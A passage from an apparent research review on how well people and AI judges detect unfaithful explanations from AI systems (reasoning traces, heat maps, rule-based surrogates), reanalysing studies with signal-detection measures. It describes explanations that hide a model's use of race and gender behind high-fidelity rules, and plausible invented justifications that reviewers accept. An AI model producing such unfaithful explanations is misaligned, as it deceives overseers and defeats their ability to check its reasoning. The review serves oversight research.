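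The step-removal measure scored surprisingly far below chance. It assumes that a trace is faithful if deleting its steps makes the answer less certain. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that can solve a problem will recover when a step is missing, so its honest trace looks unnecessary. They also suggest that an invented justification may be so closely tied to its answer that deleting any step makes the answer less certain. The measure also gave reversed results on their own traces with planted hints. It may track how tightly the text and the answer depend on each other rather than faithfulness.

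Shen and colleagues also found that language models made the best detectors. They reported F1, which combines the share of unfaithful traces caught with the share of flags that are correct, for each combination of model and subject. Their best judge scored between 65 and 79 out of 100 on traces from Llama and Qwen, but between 42 and 71 on traces from the stronger GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They conclude that stronger models write more deceptive explanations. This may be true, but F1 also falls when unfaithful traces are rarer, and random guessing scored lower on the stronger models too. The judge's prompt also contains much the same definitions of unfaithfulness that the annotators used, so a high score partly reflects the judge and the annotators applying the same rules to the same text.

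This is the basic problem with scoring readers against labels that were themselves made by reading. If a label depends only on the text, then the "faithful" and "unfaithful" texts do not overlap, the distance between them is 1, and perfect detection is possible by definition. Unfaithful traces that leave no sign in the text are labeled "faithful", and a reviewer who misses them is credited with a correct rejection. Annotators would probably have labeled Llama's tidy derivation of option B faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that people can judge only plausibility applies equally to expert annotators.

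The experts' labels may still partly reflect unfaithfulness. Angdembay and colleagues trained a probe on Llama's hint-driven traces, which were labelled using an intervention, and then applied it to the traces that the experts had labelled. Among wrong answers, the probe separated the two expert labels slightly but significantly, with an average area under the curve of 0.62. Neither a classifier trained on the text of the same hint-driven traces nor a probe trained only on the questions did better than chance. This suggests that the experts' verdicts on Llama's mistakes overlap a little with unfaithfulness as measured by the intervention, which doesn't depend on a reader's judgment. For Qwen, the same test found no separation when the hinted traces came from math problems, but an exploratory version with logic problems did find one.

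Researchers can use expert labels of this kind to test whether ordinary reviewers notice the same warning signs as specialists, or whether a language model can apply a written standard consistently. To measure how well reviewers detect unfaithful explanations, researchers still need labels from an intervention and faithful traces on comparable problems for contrast.

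## Detecting misleading heat maps, feature lists and simplified models

Earlier research on explainable AI meets part of this standard. The experimenters often built the model themselves, so they knew what it relied on without inferring it from the explanation. The studies discussed here date from 2019 to 2023 and mostly concern image classifiers and small text classifiers, not models that write out their reasoning. Experimenters seldom asked participants to flag misleading explanations. In most studies, they asked whether participants would trust or deploy the model, which a person can judge correctly while being wrong about the explanation.

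### Three ways to explain a model

A *heat map* scores each pixel of an image, or each word of a text, by how much it contributed to the output, and colours those with high scores. The simplest method uses the gradient, which is how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many copies of the image with random noise added, and integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a black image to the real one. Guided backpropagation keeps only positive values as it works back through the network, which can make its maps unfaithful. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) note in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* that methods like guided backpropagation produce much the same map even when the network's upper layers change, so their maps don't reflect what those layers do.

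A *feature list* names the words, measurements or concepts that most affected a model's output. One method for images, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), lets the user define a concept such as "hospital tag" with example pictures and measures how sensitive an output is to it. A list of TCAV scores can mislead even when every score is accurate, because it covers only the concepts somebody thought to test.

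A *simplified model* is a short set of rules, or a simple formula, that imitates the original model's outputs. Its makers usually judge it by *fidelity*, the share of cases in which the two models give the same output. An explanation with high fidelity can still be unfaithful, because two models can give the same output for different reasons. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove this with an example in which two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, always have the same value. The original model answers yes when *x*₂ ≥ 0, and the explanation is a rule that answers yes when *x*₁ ≥ 0. The explanation therefore has a fidelity of 100% but names the wrong feature.

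Rules can hide a model's use of forbidden features even when other features copy them imperfectly, and real features are rarely perfect copies of each other. Let *e* be the share of cases in which the best unrestricted set of rules disagrees with the original model, and *r* the share in which the best model without the forbidden features disagrees with the original. Let *a* be the extra disagreement from explaining that second model with rules that also avoid the forbidden features. Lakkaraju and Bastani show that some set of rules hides the forbidden features and disagrees with the original model in at most *e* + 2*r* + *a* of cases. If these values are 1%, 2% and 1%, the limit is 6%, so a company could conceal its use of race behind an explanation with at least 94% fidelity.

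### Known and unknown shortcuts

People trust heat maps as a safety check partly because of successful demonstrations. In one that Adebayo and colleagues describe, a heat map showed that a classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them. They point out that in many such cases the researchers already knew or suspected the fault, and they designed an experiment to find out what happens when the user has no such prior knowledge or suspicion.

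The researchers added a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class, as a shortcut the model could learn. The images were X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. To confirm that a model had learned the shortcut, they added it to images that the model had put in other classes and counted how often the model switched. They classed a model as defective if it switched more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it switched less than 10% of the time for every shortcut and class.

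The researchers then showed a dog-breed classifier to 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend it for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Its outputs came with SmoothGrad heat maps, TCAV scores, the training images that had most influenced each output, or no explanation. The researchers randomly chose which participants to tell about possible shortcuts beforehand. The table gives the median ratings.

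| Explanation | Sound model, uninformed | Defective model, uninformed | Sound model, informed | Defective model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Informed participants conclusively rejected the defective models only with TCAV, and uninformed participants did not do so with any method. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these explanations can confirm a visible shortcut the user already suspects but are ineffective at revealing an unknown one.

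On a slightly different reading of the medians, the drop from the sound model to the defective one reflects sensitivity, and the general level of the ratings reflects the criterion. Uninformed participants with heat maps or TCAV scores rated the defective model a point lower, so they may have noticed something, though not enough to reject it. Those who saw influential training images gave both models a 3. They were warier than people without explanations, who gave a 4, but no better at telling the models apart. Telling participants about shortcuts lowered both TCAV ratings by a point, so the warning may have made people stricter without making them more perceptive. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to prove this, and one-point differences may not mean much. Informed participants who saw no explanation even rated the defective model above the sound one.

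Automatic tests on the X-rays help explain why TCAV depends so much on knowing what to look for. Sound and defective models did not differ significantly in their scores for anatomical concepts such as the wrist and finger joints. The scores revealed the defect only when the researchers tested the tag or the stripes as a concept, and the blur was hard to detect even then.

Heat maps also showed the blur poorly. The researchers compared the maps from defective models with an ideal map that marked only the shortcut, on a scale where 1 means the two are identical. For the hand X-rays, the maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 with the tag but only 0.13 to 0.21 with the blur, so even a reader who knew about the blur would have found little trace of it.

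### Heat maps that highlight unused shortcuts

Heat maps can also raise suspicion about a sound model. Adebayo and colleagues ran tagged images through models that had not learned to rely on the tag, and compared the resulting heat maps with the same ideal map. These are the similarity scores for the dog photographs.

| Method | Defective model | Sound model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
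| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The heat maps matched the tag about as well whether or not the model depended on it. The gap between defective and sound models was usually wider for hand X-rays, where defective models scored 0.65 to 0.81 and sound ones 0.46 to 0.61. TCAV did better on this test because its scores did not indicate that the sound models used the shortcuts.

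A reader who rejects a sound model because a heat map highlights the tag has raised a false alarm about the model and missed that the map is unfaithful. Studies that record only whether people would deploy a model cannot separate these two mistakes.

The similarity measure evidently behaves very differently from one set of images to another, so its scores need to be interpreted with care. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied to Adebayo and colleagues and tried the same measure on artificial heat maps. Maps of pure noise scored 0.965, against 1.000 for perfect ones, whereas Adebayo and colleagues had found that unrelated images score close to zero.

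Cardozo and colleagues propose a different test, in which a trained classifier judges the explanations instead of a person. For each shortcut, they trained 100 defective and 100 sound models to recognise simple shapes. The classifier learned from explanations of 70 models of each kind, then judged whether explanations of the other 60 came from sound or defective models. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. With heat maps, the classifier was right 80% of the time when the shortcut was a small square, 83% when it was a stripe and 72% when it was noise across the whole image. Its accuracy was 80 to 89% when the explanations were influential training images, and 71 to 74% when they were concept scores.

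For an unbiased detector, the heat-map results correspond to a *d*′ of about 1.1 to 1.9. They also give lower bounds of 0.43 to 0.66 on the distance between the heat maps of sound and defective models, using the same distance measure as for reasoning traces. Heat maps can therefore contain substantial evidence about shortcuts, but people may fail to use it.

This does not show that a reader could find an *unknown* shortcut. The classifier had learned from the labelled explanations of 140 models, half of which used the shortcut it later had to detect. A reviewer usually has one model and no such examples. The classifier also seems to have used signs that a person would find meaningless. Some test images had no shortcut and came from classes that the shortcut didn't affect, so even an ideal explanation would not have revealed it. Using influential training images, the classifier still reached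 83 to 86% on these test images when the shortcut was the stripe or the square. Cardozo and colleagues describe the information as often imperceptible to human users.

### Rules that leave out race and gender

Lakkaraju and Bastani tested simplified models on law students who knew at least something about bail decisions. They first asked 47 students which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should use to predict whether that person would flee or commit another crime. Race and gender topped the list of facts to leave out, while previous jail time and failures to appear in court topped the list of facts to use.

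The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the two facts the students wanted. Because the model consisted of readable rules, they could show it to some students and learn what people thought of it when they knew how it worked. Other students saw one of three simplified versions. All 41 students in this part of the study said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

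| What students saw | Race and gender | Jail and court record | Fidelity | Would deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | included | absent | 100% | 9.1% |
| First explanation | absent | absent | 97.3% | 70% |
| Second explanation | included | included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Third explanation | absent | included | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so the percentages are rough, but the difference between 9.1% and 88% is too large to be due to chance. The students had read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

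Their reasoning was sound if the rules they were shown were true. They rejected the model when they saw race and gender in the rules and usually accepted it when they didn't. They could not have known from the third explanation alone that it was unfaithful, because a fair model could have used exactly those rules. If honest explanations of fair models look the same as this one, readers' sensitivity to the difference is zero, and legal expertise cannot raise it.

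The second explanation was also unfaithful, since it included jail and court records that the model never used. It still led students to correctly reject the model, because it mentioned race and gender. The study did not ask students to flag unfaithful explanations, and rejecting the model for this reason does not show that they could.

Someone who can query the model has a better chance of detecting a misleading explanation. Schneider, Meske and Vlachos prove in *Deceptive AI Explanations* (2020) that an omission is detectable if two inputs differ only in the omitted feature and the model treats them differently. For example, the third explanation would be exposed if two defendants who differed only in race got different predictions. Real records may contain no such pair. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six other students explore the model interactively, for example by asking how it treated defendants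 of different races, and only one would have deployed it. Six people are too few for an estimate, but the result is consistent with the idea that querying the model helps.

### Random, invented and altered reasons

Lakkaraju and Bastani made their explanations as acceptable as possible. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) instead used random explanations in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*. Their participants reviewed 15 tweets labelled offensive or not offensive by a classifier that was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. Some saw highlights on the four words that had most influenced each label, some saw four random words highlighted in the same way, and some saw no highlights. Of 327 participants, 286 gave usable answers. The table shows their average trust in the system on a 19-item questionnaire, where a higher score means more trust.

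| Classifier's accuracy | Truthful highlights | Random highlights | No highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Random highlights led to less trust than truthful ones only with the 76% classifier. The difference was substantial, at 0.4 points or about 0.8 standard deviations. Participants in that group also felt they understood the system less. With the best classifier, highlights lowered trust by 0.3 points whether they were truthful or random, although participants changed their own labels to match the classifier's more often when the highlights were truthful. A reviewer who mostly sees right answers may have little reason to study the highlights.

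This test measured trust, and participants did not flag highlights as misleading, so hit and false alarm rates cannot be calculated. The random highlights were also somewhat informative. When the classifiers were given only the four random words, they reproduced 72 to 77% of their original labels, compared with 97 to 100% for the truthful words.

A greater limitation is that random words usually look senseless, so these explanations were both unfaithful and implausible. Papenmeier and colleagues recommend testing unfaithful explanations that look meaningful. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues did this in *My, my, how can I resist you?* (2023). They asked 80 participants to guess whether old Eurovision Song Contest entries had come first or last. Participants then saw suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, which the researchers had set to be right half the time. For half of the participants,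 each suggestion came with a justification that ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics.

Fewer people followed the suggestions when they came with these invented justifications, yet this group reported more trust in the AI. The lower rate of following may not mean that people detected the problem, because this group had already guessed better before seeing any suggestion (70% right against 63%) and so had more reason to keep its own answers. The trust result comes from a questionnaire that only 31 people completed. The study also had no group with faithful explanations, so it cannot show whether people could tell the two kinds apart.

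In a user study by Schneider and colleagues, participants judged answers rather than explanations, though the researchers present the results as evidence that deceptive explanations fool people. Each of the 200 participants saw 25 film reviews that a classifier had labelled positive or negative, with the supporting words highlighted, and rated from 1 to 5 whether the label was correct. For some reviews, the researchers reversed the label and highlighted the words that best supported the false one. They excluded people who answered too fast or gave the same answer every time, which left 140. Average agreement was 3.74 for the original labels and 3.58 for the reversed ones.

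The difference is statistically significant but tiny. If the answers had a standard deviation of a little over a point, as is common on five-point scales, *d*′ is between 0.1 and 0.15. Readers can usually tell from a film review whether the writer liked the film, and the classifier was right about 87% of the time, so participants who read the reviews and used the ends of the scale would have averaged about 4.5 for the original labels and 1.5 for the reversed ones. The low *d*′ probably reflects how carefully these online workers read more than how well people can judge an explanation.

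Only machine detectors were tested on altered heat maps. Schneider and colleagues either removed chosen words from the maps, as someone might to hide the influence of gender, or multiplied every word's score by a random factor. A neural network trained on labelled examples rarely exceeded 60% accuracy on slight alterations, where guessing gives 50%, but passed 90% when the alterations were strong enough. The paper's summary figure of over 80% is for detectors with sufficient knowledge of the subject.

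A second type of detector needed no labelled examples. It used 35 models trained as stand-ins for the original, and checked whether the explanations under test differed from the stand-ins' explanations by more than those differed from one another. This reliably detected maps in which the random factor changed scores by up to 80%, but missed some with weaker distortion. Human reviewers who see one map at a time cannot make this comparison.

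### The spread of detection rates

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, reviewed 97 papers with user studies and found large differences in how often explanations helped people notice faults. The detection rate for wrong decisions was high in one study, about 50% in another and lower in a third. For biases in the features that a model used, the rate was about 50% in one study and somewhat higher in another. The best figure was for discrimination in a model's decisions, which people identified with 88.9% accuracy, although only 66.7% described it correctly. Studies of perceived unfairness had inconsistent results.

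None of these figures is a detection rate for unfaithful explanations, and without the matching false-alarm rates they are not measures of sensitivity either.

Rong and colleagues add that most user studies do not thoroughly check beforehand whether their explanations are faithful. When participants in such a study miss a fault, the explanation may never have shown it. The results, from under 50% to almost 90%, therefore reflect differences in people, faults and explanations, and their average would not be a meaningful estimate of human ability.

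### How readers judge an explanation against their own

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, offer an account of what readers do with a heat map. People first assume that the AI will decide as they would. They then compare the map with the one that they would have drawn to justify each possible answer, and shift their belief towards the answer whose map is more similar. In mathematical form,

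*P*(*c* | *e*, *x*) ∝ *P*(*c* | *x*) × exp(−λ[1 − sim(*e*, *e*<sub>*c*</sub>)])

Here *x* is the image, *c* is a possible answer, *e* is the heat map shown, and *e*<sub>*c*</sub> is the map the reader would draw for *c*. *P*(*c* | *x*) is the reader's belief, before seeing the map, that the AI chose *c*. The similarity is 1 for identical maps, and λ sets how quickly belief falls as the maps become less similar.

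Suppose a reader is 73% sure that an AI has labelled a picture correctly. The AI's heat map has a similarity of 0.3 to the map the reader would draw for the correct label and 0.7 to the map they would draw for the only alternative. If λ is 5, the reader's odds on the correct label are multiplied by exp(−5 × 0.4), or about 0.14, and their confidence in it falls to 27%.

Yang and colleagues tested whether heat maps help people predict an AI's choices. They used 89 images, each with two possible labels, and the AI had labelled only 30 correctly. One group predicted the AI's choice from the image alone, and another also saw a heat map. Other participants drew the regions they thought mattered for each label. Without heat maps, people expected the AI to be right on 73% of trials, more than twice its actual rate. Heat maps made predictions 14 percentage points more accurate when the AI was wrong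 and about 3 points less accurate when it was right.

The theory's predictions closely followed people's answers, with a rank correlation of 0.86. Some of that correlation comes from the initial beliefs, which the researchers measured instead of predicting. But the full theory predicted people's answers significantly better than the initial beliefs alone, so the comparison between maps seems to capture part of how people respond.

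The formula has no term for whether the map is faithful, so a faithful map and a forged one have the same predicted effect if they are equally similar to what the reader would have drawn. Yang and colleagues studied how people predict the AI's answers, not how they flag unfaithful explanations. If a reviewer made the same comparison and flagged the explanations least like their own, they would detect unfaithful explanations that look odd, as random highlights often do. Their *d*′ would be zero when faithful and unfaithful explanations look equally natural.

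Sensitivity could even be negative, meaning that reviewers flag faithful explanations more often than unfaithful ones. If a model has strange or objectionable reasons, its faithful explanations will look wrong, and an unfaithful one can look better by giving reasons that people want to hear. The law students' answers fit this pattern, in that 91% rejected the model after seeing its true rules and about 12% did after seeing rules that hid race and gender. The students were judging the model and were right to dislike the true rules, but a reviewer who judged faithfulness by the same reaction would flag the faithful explanation and accept the unfaithful one.

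The theory predicts less about tasks in which readers have no explanation of their own to compare with the AI's. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) used one such task, telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, which people get right only about 60% of the time. Word highlights from popular methods did not clearly help participants predict how a classifier would label new reviews. Participants seem to have followed the highlights anyway, since more than 40% of their edits fell on highlighted words when they tried to make the classifier less confident. They were better at lowering its confidence when they had a simplified linear model that imitated the classifier, so an explanation can teach people something useful about a model even in an unfamiliar task.

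A reader also can't tell from an odd explanation alone whether the model or the explanation is at fault. If a heat map highlights the snow in a picture of a wolf, the classifier may be relying on the snow, or the map may be unfaithful to a classifier that relies on the wolf. The map would look wrong to the reader in both cases. Running the classifier on the same picture with the snow removed would help to tell which is true.

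## How willing reviewers are to flag an explanation

Reviewers may pass an explanation they find odd, or flag one to be safe even though they see nothing wrong with it. The criterion, *c*, is positive for reviewers who are reluctant to flag, and it can change for reasons unrelated to whether the explanation is faithful. In the experiments that measure *c*, participants are asked to flag wrong answers, planted errors or invalid arguments, so the results are indirect evidence of how readily people flag unfaithful explanations.

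### Wrong answers to hard science questions

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied people who could follow an explanation but usually couldn't check the answer. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 answered mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a hard entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The participants were high-school graduates recruited online. Each judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a $0.25 bonus for every correct judgement.

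The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the problem and the answer. Each of the others also saw the model's full reasoning trace, a summary of it, a short argument that the answer was right, or arguments both for and against the answer. A different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the arguments. For the one-sided version, the researchers prompted it to explain why the answer was correct, even when the answer was wrong.

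Palod and colleagues report each group's accuracy and the share of right answers it accepted. Half of the answers were wrong, so the share of wrong answers that a group flagged as wrong is twice its accuracy minus the share of right answers it accepted. For the trace group, this is 2 × 60.4 − 76.0, or 44.8%. In the table, a hit is a wrong answer that a participant flagged as wrong, and a false alarm is a right answer flagged as wrong.

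| What participants saw | Hits | False alarms | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 47% | 39% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Reasoning trace | 45% | 24% | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Summary of the trace | 48% | 35% | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| One-sided argument | 42% | 25% | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Arguments for and against | 53% | 32% | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones, and that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without helping them do this. The recalculated figures suggest that traces help too. People who saw traces had about the same sensitivity as people who saw both sides, and both groups had an accuracy of 60.4%. The two groups differed in their criterion. The trace group accepted more answers than the answer-only group, but most of the extra answers were right. Consistent with this, the paper's measure of false trust,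 the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was 47% in the answer-only group and between 41% and 44% in all four groups that saw explanations.

One of the paper's examples suggests why two-sided arguments might make people more willing to flag errors without making them better at detecting them. DeepSeek-R1 had solved an integral correctly. The argument against its answer was that someone might misapply a symmetry property or make a mistake when integrating by parts. Neither was a mistake the model had actually made, and a similar list of possible mistakes could be written for almost any answer. Reading such lists could make people more doubtful of both right and wrong answers.

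These values are all rough, because with about 200 judgements per group, half of them about wrong answers, the standard error is nearly 0.2 for each *d*′ and 0.1 for each *c*. The difference in criterion between the trace group and the two-sided group is 0.23, which is less than two standard errors. Even the rise in *d*′ from 0.2 to 0.6 could be due to chance. The true uncertainty is larger, because each person made eight judgements and four of the problems were the same for everyone. The study can't establish that traces and two-sided arguments differ only in their effect on the criterion, but it gives no good reason to think that only two-sided arguments improve discrimination.

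After each judgement, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments and 56.5% of the reasoning traces. The model that gave the answer wrote the traces while working towards it, though they may not be faithful. A different model wrote the one-sided arguments afterwards, knowing only the problem and the answer. Participants therefore felt they understood the model more often when they read text it hadn't written. They did not have to say whether an explanation was faithful, so their responses measure plausibility.

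Reviewers' criterion, meaning how willing they were to flag an explanation, varied much more with these ratings than between the groups. The published percentages are precise enough to recover the trace group's actual counts.

| How participants rated the trace | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 8 of 51 | 7 of 62 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Not helpful | 38 of 49 | 18 of 38 | 0.8 | −0.3 |

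The difference in *c* is about seven standard errors, but the difference in *d*′ could be due to chance. When people thought a trace had shown them how the model worked, they accepted almost everything. It isn't clear whether their opinion of the trace shaped their judgment of the answer or the reverse, because they rated the trace after judging the answer. Some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected its conclusion.

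### The comparison with lie detection

The answer-only group's results closely resemble those of people trying to spot lies. In 2006, the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled studies with more than 24,000 judges, who had no special training or equipment. The judges identified 47% of lies and mistook 39% of true statements for lies, which gives a *d*′ of 0.2 and a *c* of 0.2. The exact match is partly luck, because the answer-only group had so few participants, but in both tasks people could barely tell true from false and leaned towards believing what they were told.

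The communication researcher Timothy Levine explains this leaning with his truth-default theory. He argues that people assume what others tell them is honest unless something prompts them to consider deception, such as a known motive to lie or a conflict with facts they already know. He considers this a sensible default because most statements are honest. In his view, people mostly catch lies through outside evidence or a confession, and seldom by studying the speaker's behavior.

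If reviewers treat explanations in the same way, they will not suspect a textbook derivation that hides the model's use of a hint. They might become suspicious after seeing a second run of the same question with the hint removed. The comparison is limited because a model can give an unfaithful explanation without anything like an intention to deceive, and because reviewers whose job is to find such explanations already have a reason to be suspicious.

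### Agreement with the conclusion

Whether reviewers accept a conclusion strongly affects how willing they are to flag the explanation for it. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) showed this with moral judgements about everyday situations. Each of the 800 participants saw a picture, a short description, a verdict that the behaviour was acceptable or unacceptable, and step-by-step reasoning for that verdict. The researchers left some explanations intact and planted an error in each of the others by skipping a step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. Separately, they varied whether the verdict matched the one most people had given.

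Participants then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. The experiment therefore measured how well they detected planted errors, and the explanations did not have to be faithful to any model. For the table's *d*′ and *c*, flags on the intact reasoning count as false alarms.

| Error in the reasoning | Flagged, usual verdict | *d*′ | *c* | Flagged, opposite verdict | *d*′ | *c* |
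|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | – | – | 27% | – | – |
| Skipped step | 31% | 1.3 | 1.1 | 48% | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 1.9 | 0.8 | 82% | 1.5 | −0.2 |
| Invented detail | 51% | 1.8 | 0.9 | 78% | 1.4 | −0.1 |

People flagged more explanations when they disliked the verdict, whether or not the reasoning contained a contradiction. They caught 82% of contradictions, compared with 55% when the verdict was the usual one, but they also flagged 27% of the intact reasoning, compared with 4%. Their criterion, or threshold for flagging, fell by between 0.8 and 1.0, and their sensitivity did not improve. Park and colleagues argue that people examine reasoning less closely when they agree with the outcome. That may be true, and it would fit with other evidence that people check less when they rely on a system, but a change in threshold is enough to explain these figures.

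The table doesn't show that disagreement made people worse at finding errors. An argument for a verdict that most people reject may well rest on a weak premise, even if nobody planted an error in it, so some of the 27% may be fair criticism. The *d*′ values for the usual verdict also depend heavily on the 4%. If it were 7%, the *d*′ for contradictions would fall from 1.9 to 1.6, close to the 1.5 for the opposite verdict.

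Psychologists have studied the same effect for decades as belief bias. A standard example is the argument that all flowers have petals and all roses have petals, so all roses are flowers. The argument is invalid because things other than flowers could have petals, but many people accept it because the conclusion is true. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) combined 22 studies with 993 participants. Overall, a believable conclusion made people readier to call an argument valid but did not change how well they told valid arguments from invalid ones, though some individuals departed from this pattern.

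The shift is similar in size to the one in the moral judgements. Trippas, Handley and Verde (2014), in *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning*, gave 76 students 64 such arguments each. If calling an argument invalid counts as flagging it, *c* was 0.62 for believable conclusions and −0.14 for unbelievable ones. Sensitivity was also slightly lower for believable conclusions, at 0.57 against 0.76. The criterion shifted by about 1.1 among students with lower scores on a reasoning test and by about 0.4 among those with higher scores, so reasoning ability seems to reduce the shift.

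Belief bias matters most for oversight when a right answer comes with an unfaithful explanation. The reviewer will probably agree with the answer, and studies of belief bias suggest that they will then want more evidence before flagging the explanation.

### Confident wording and ease of reading

Park and colleagues also had GPT-4 rewrite the reasoning in a confident or hesitant tone, adding words such as "definitely" or "perhaps" without changing the content. With the usual verdict, participants flagged 31% of the confident versions and 38% of the neutral ones. With the opposite verdict, they flagged 52% and 62%, respectively. They flagged hesitant versions about as often as neutral ones.

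The figures for tone include the intact reasoning, although the paper says they cover the three types of planted error and describes the result as a drop in error detection. Averaged over the three tones, participants flagged about 35% of the reasoning with the usual verdict and 59% with the opposite verdict. The main results give those averages only if the intact reasoning is included. Without it, they would be 46% and 69%. The results for tone therefore mix hits with false alarms. They show that people flag less when the wording is confident, but not whether they also become worse at telling sound reasoning from faulty reasoning. If the whole effect is a change of criterion, the shift is roughly 0.2 to 0.3, far smaller than the effect of the verdict.

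Even a small effect could matter if models regularly sound confident. Park and colleagues checked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found markers of certainty in 23 to 36% of outputs and markers of doubt in 4 to 9%. Those models are now old, and the proportions may have changed.

Fluency, or how easily people take something in, might also influence how readily they accept it. Some psychologists have proposed that harder-to-read text makes people slow down and think. Trippas, Handley and Verde tested this by giving half of their students the arguments in small, pale, script-like type. Those students did worse, with a sensitivity of 0.51 compared with 0.92 for ordinary type. Their criterion, averaged over believable and unbelievable conclusions, was almost the same as the other students', and belief influenced it about as much. Poor legibility made the task harder without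 making people more sceptical. The experiment did not test the effect of fluent writing, which may still encourage people to accept what they read.

### Reasons attached to an AI's verdict

In Benk and Miller's word puzzles, people were cautious about saying that a theme was present, with a baseline *c* of 1.16. An AI recommendation alone lowered *c* by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34, the largest shift in the experiment. If *d*′ were 1, for example, the larger shift would raise the share of real themes that people accepted from 25% to 37%, and the share of false ones from 5% to 9%.

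This result shows that the way an AI presents its help can move people's threshold for saying yes without a detectable change in their ability. It doesn't directly show whether reviewers would be more or less willing to flag explanations, because that depends on the question they are asked. Saying yes on weaker evidence means flagging less if the question is "Does this explanation hold up?" and more if it is "Is something wrong with this explanation?" People who said yes more often were also not necessarily following the AI more often, since it sometimes recommended "theme present" and sometimes "theme absent".

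It's also uncertain how much of the larger shift came from the explanation, because Benk and Miller added cues about the AI's uncertainty along with it and report no direct test of the difference between 0.34 and 0.19. Their results on knowledge are less reassuring than those on belief bias. Participants who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but their criterion was no different from that of other participants.

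Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, tested explanations that argued for false claims. Their 1,192 participants rated either news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), then saw feedback from an AI and could change their rating. Some participants saw only a verdict of true or false, and others also saw reasons for it. About half of the verdicts were wrong.

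The trivia items need some caution because at least one of the paper's examples has its labels reversed, treating "The black box in a plane is black" as true when flight recorders are bright orange. The main results come from the 589 people who rated headlines, and the published version, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), reports only on them. A wrong verdict without reasons raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding reasons raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72.

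These explanations would lower the hit rate of someone judging whether the AI's verdict is wrong. To tell whether they shift the criterion or reduce sensitivity, we also need to know how explanations affect judgments of correct verdicts. Danry and colleagues found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings by 0.3 to 0.4 points more than honest ones did, and concluded that deceptive explanations are more persuasive. If so, they would also reduce sensitivity. But part of the difference may come from the rating scale. Someone who already rates a true headline 4 can move up only one point after honest feedback but down three after deceptive feedback.

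In the experiment, researchers gave GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, a headline and the beginning of a sentence, such as "This is FALSE because", and the model completed the sentence. The researchers chose the verdict, so both the honest and the deceptive explanations justified a conclusion the model had been given. The experiment therefore compared explanations for true verdicts with explanations for false ones, not faithful explanations with unfaithful ones.

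Readers did notice when a deceptive explanation failed to logically support its verdict. Their belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower than when the explanation supported the verdict, but there was no significant effect for true headlines. People who scored high on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better protected against deceptive explanations.

AI reviewers show similar shifts. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) found that plausible explanations moved the average criterion of 14 AI judges towards acceptance.

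### Telling people to be sceptical

If reviewers accept too much, an obvious remedy is to tell them to be more critical. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tried this with 131 people in four small experiments. Participants sorted images, either into two types of geometric shape or into real photographs and AI-generated pictures, first on their own and later with unexplained advice that they believed came from an AI. The advice was right about 90% of the time at the beginning and end of the session, but as little as 45% of the time in the middle.

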